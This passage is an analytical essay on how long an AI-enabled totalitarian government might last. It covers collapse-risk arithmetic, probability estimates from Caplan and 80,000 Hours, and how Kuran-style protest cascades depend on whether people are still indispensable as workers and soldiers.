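Technical failure is more likely than discussions of error correction suggest. Keeping a file intact for a thousand years is much easier than writing instructions that will still make sense by then. Machines that share the same software can also share the same fault, so one bad update might make a million drones stop obeying at once, which rarely happens with a million soldiers.

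A government would have to keep all these risks extremely low to last. With a 1% chance of collapse each year, it would have a 37% chance of surviving a century and almost none of surviving a millennium. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would have to keep the annual risk below 0.07%, and no government has shown that it can get near that level.

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last a thousand more (Econlib, 2008). 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both numbers are guesses. They are also for a government that lasts longer than most people would require to call a loss permanent, since one that lasted eighty years would outlive nearly everyone who opposed it at the start.

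### Before and after people become dispensable

The effect of a cascade could therefore depend heavily on when it happens. While a government still needs its workers and soldiers, a gap in its control over communication could be enough to bring it down. Years later, when it no longer needs them, an equally large crowd might change nothing. Such a crowd could still form in Kuran's model, because people in the model do not protest in the hope of winning.

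Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of a gap long enough for a cascade, and that a third of cascades succeed, close to the recent success rate of nonviolent campaigns. If people remain indispensable for another 15 years, the chance of at least one success is about 22%. If they remain so for only five years, it is about 8%. To do lasting harm, a filter would only have to work until the government could manage without the people it was deceiving.

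Winning early might not be enough either. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that frightened elites often gave people the vote because nobody would have believed a promise of money, which the elites could break as soon as the crowds went home. Voters could use elections to defend what they had won. But a government that no longer feared strikes or mutinies could cancel the elections too. An early movement would need to win something that would still restrain the government later, such as a share in the ownership of AI companies or joint control over the machines that replace soldiers. Even these would work only if somebody could enforce them.

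People who organised only after they had become dispensable would still have some power. A faction of the elite might want their support against another faction, or a foreign government might take their side. The machines might also have instructions not to fire on unarmed people, which could protect a crowd as long as the rulers couldn't change those instructions. But in each case the outcome would depend mostly on people outside the crowd.
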